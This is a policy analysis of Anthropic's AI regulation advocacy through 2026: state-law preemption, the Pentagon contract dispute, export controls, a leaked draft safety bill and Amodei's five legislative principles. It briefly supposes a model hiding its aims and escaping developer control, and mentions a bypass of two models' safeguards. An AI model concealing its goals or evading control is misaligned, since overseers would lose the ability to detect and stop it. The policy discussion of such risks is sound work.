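Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in exchange. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, although most of his industry wanted it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Dozens of state attorneys general and many Republican governors had also objected, so the ban would probably have failed without his opposition.

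The case for preemption has some merit. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal framework should replace it. The White House has proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would override state laws for three years and put some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan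 introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which requires outside evaluators to assess frontier companies. It became the main bill to compare with Anthropic's.

### Influence or exposure?

Important customers can also hurt Anthropic, as one did in February 2026. The Department of War, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, and Anthropic went to court.

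Anthropic's position at the frontier gave it some power, since an outside advocate would have had nothing to refuse the military. But refusing didn't get the department to accept Anthropic's terms. Anthropic lost business that a rival could take over, and the government found a way to punish it. The dispute was about how the state may use AI, so it isn't direct evidence of whether Anthropic can get safety laws passed.

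On June 10 Anthropic published Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for much more than transparency. Amodei wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's accompanying framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would make them much harder to ignore than California's.

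Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size limits somewhat weaken that accusation, because they exempt most new companies and would apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

Two days later, the Trump administration used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's own Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after somebody had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both. According to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. Amodei had asked for a blocking power with "protective measures against political favoritism", but the power the government used had hardly any.

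Despite these quarrels, Anthropic was one of six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29th. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

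Anthropic may have influenced the accord's provision on evaluators, since Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry 17 days earlier. But the summer's accidents had given everyone a reason to want outside checks. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary, and the accord included neither the mandatory testing nor the power to block models that Amodei had asked for in June.

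### The draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). However, the bill was weaker than the framework on the points that matter most.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to do the following:

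1. Learn of the danger, probably from an evaluator that the company had chosen and paid. The evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report an imminent risk.
2. Petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
3. Persuade a judge who owed no deference to the department or the evaluator, and who had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

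The draft made Nathan Calvin of Encode "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The word "imminent" is also a problem for loss of control, because if a model is hiding its aims, there may be no clear evidence of imminent danger until it acts, and by then a court order might be useless.

The evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the three laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass, would lose most of their force. The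 FRONTIER Act would weaken them in much the same way, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because it might cause a catastrophe. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no law. Hashim praised its rules on company security and its attention to automated AI research. But the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's complaint in June that Congress can take years to act while AI changes in months.

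Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz reprints. He said the draft had gone to a few congressional offices that wanted to see the June ideas as legislation, and that it left out some things Anthropic wants in law, including Amodei's ideas on pacing. He also said some members of Congress won't pass a bill unless it limits regulation. But he agreed that the preemption clause was imprecise, and said Anthropic would rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The thresholds came from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

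He defended the court's role more firmly, because the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. What happened to Fable 5 makes that a fair concern. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, provided the company can get to court quickly. He notes that under workplace safety law, which Cimino offered as a comparison, officials can get an emergency order without warning the employer. A similar arrangement would have addressed Anthropic's concern without leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers prepared their case.

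Hashim thinks the draft was Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government that had targeted it. If so, the disputes over the military contract and the export controls led Anthropic to ask for weaker laws. Being at the frontier gave Anthropic access to the congressional offices that received the draft, but also a reason to fear the power it had asked Congress to create.

### The five principles

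On November 30, Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also said that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

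The table shows how Anthropic's position moved during 2026.

| | June framework | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Qualified, with standards set by governments and industry | Registered, but without a licence | Testing and auditing, plus evaluators inside the company |
| State safety laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides most existing ones, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks | States may go further in most areas |
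| Speed of development | No limit | No general limit | A mandatory wait before a company uses a new frontier model to build better ones |

The November principles are stronger than anything Anthropic had asked for before, and the criticism in October probably helped. Calvin, Bullock and other outsiders had no frontier models, but within days they got Anthropic to promise to rewrite its own bill. An outside advocate may sometimes get a stronger law by embarrassing a company involved in the negotiations than by joining them.

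So far the principles exist only in an essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that they had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, points out that this may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. That is more than most safety charities could spend, but a rival group backed by AI investors had raised several times as much.

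Anthropic's influence will be easier to judge once there is new bill text. If the company circulates a draft that leaves state laws standing and includes the speed limit, it will be asking Congress for something none of its competitors has yet accepted as law. If the speed limit is dropped in negotiations and the preemption clause returns, Hashim's explanation will look right.

### What Anthropic hasn't asked for

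Advocates of a pause want a frontier company to use its access to push for much broader restrictions on AI, such as an international treaty. MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors check compliance. It would forbid some training not covered by the law proposed in Anthropic's June framework, which doesn't apply to models below 10²⁵. MIRI admits that its treaty would give up America's lead, delay some of AI's benefits and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a public campaign called Team Human that also demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

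Anthropic has never publicly asked a government for a treaty of this kind or for a verified halt. It came closest with its June 2026 statement that the world should have the option to pause. Amodei's plan for coordinating with China on AI safety is much more modest than a treaty. In his June essay, he wrote that AI might soon need much stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials, but that governments shouldn't get ahead of the evidence.

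Anthropic's defenders could say that a request for a treaty would fail and use up goodwill the company needs for smaller laws. That might be true of this White House, which barely tolerates Amodei's current requests. But Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable, so he wouldn't necessarily ask for one even if Congress were receptive. More influence for Anthropic would therefore help pause advocates only with measures he already supports.

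Both sides could support preparing for a pause before anyone has agreed to one. Congress could pay for research on detecting secret training runs, or require new data centres to allow inspections later. But none of Amodei's five principles deals with checking on developers in other countries.
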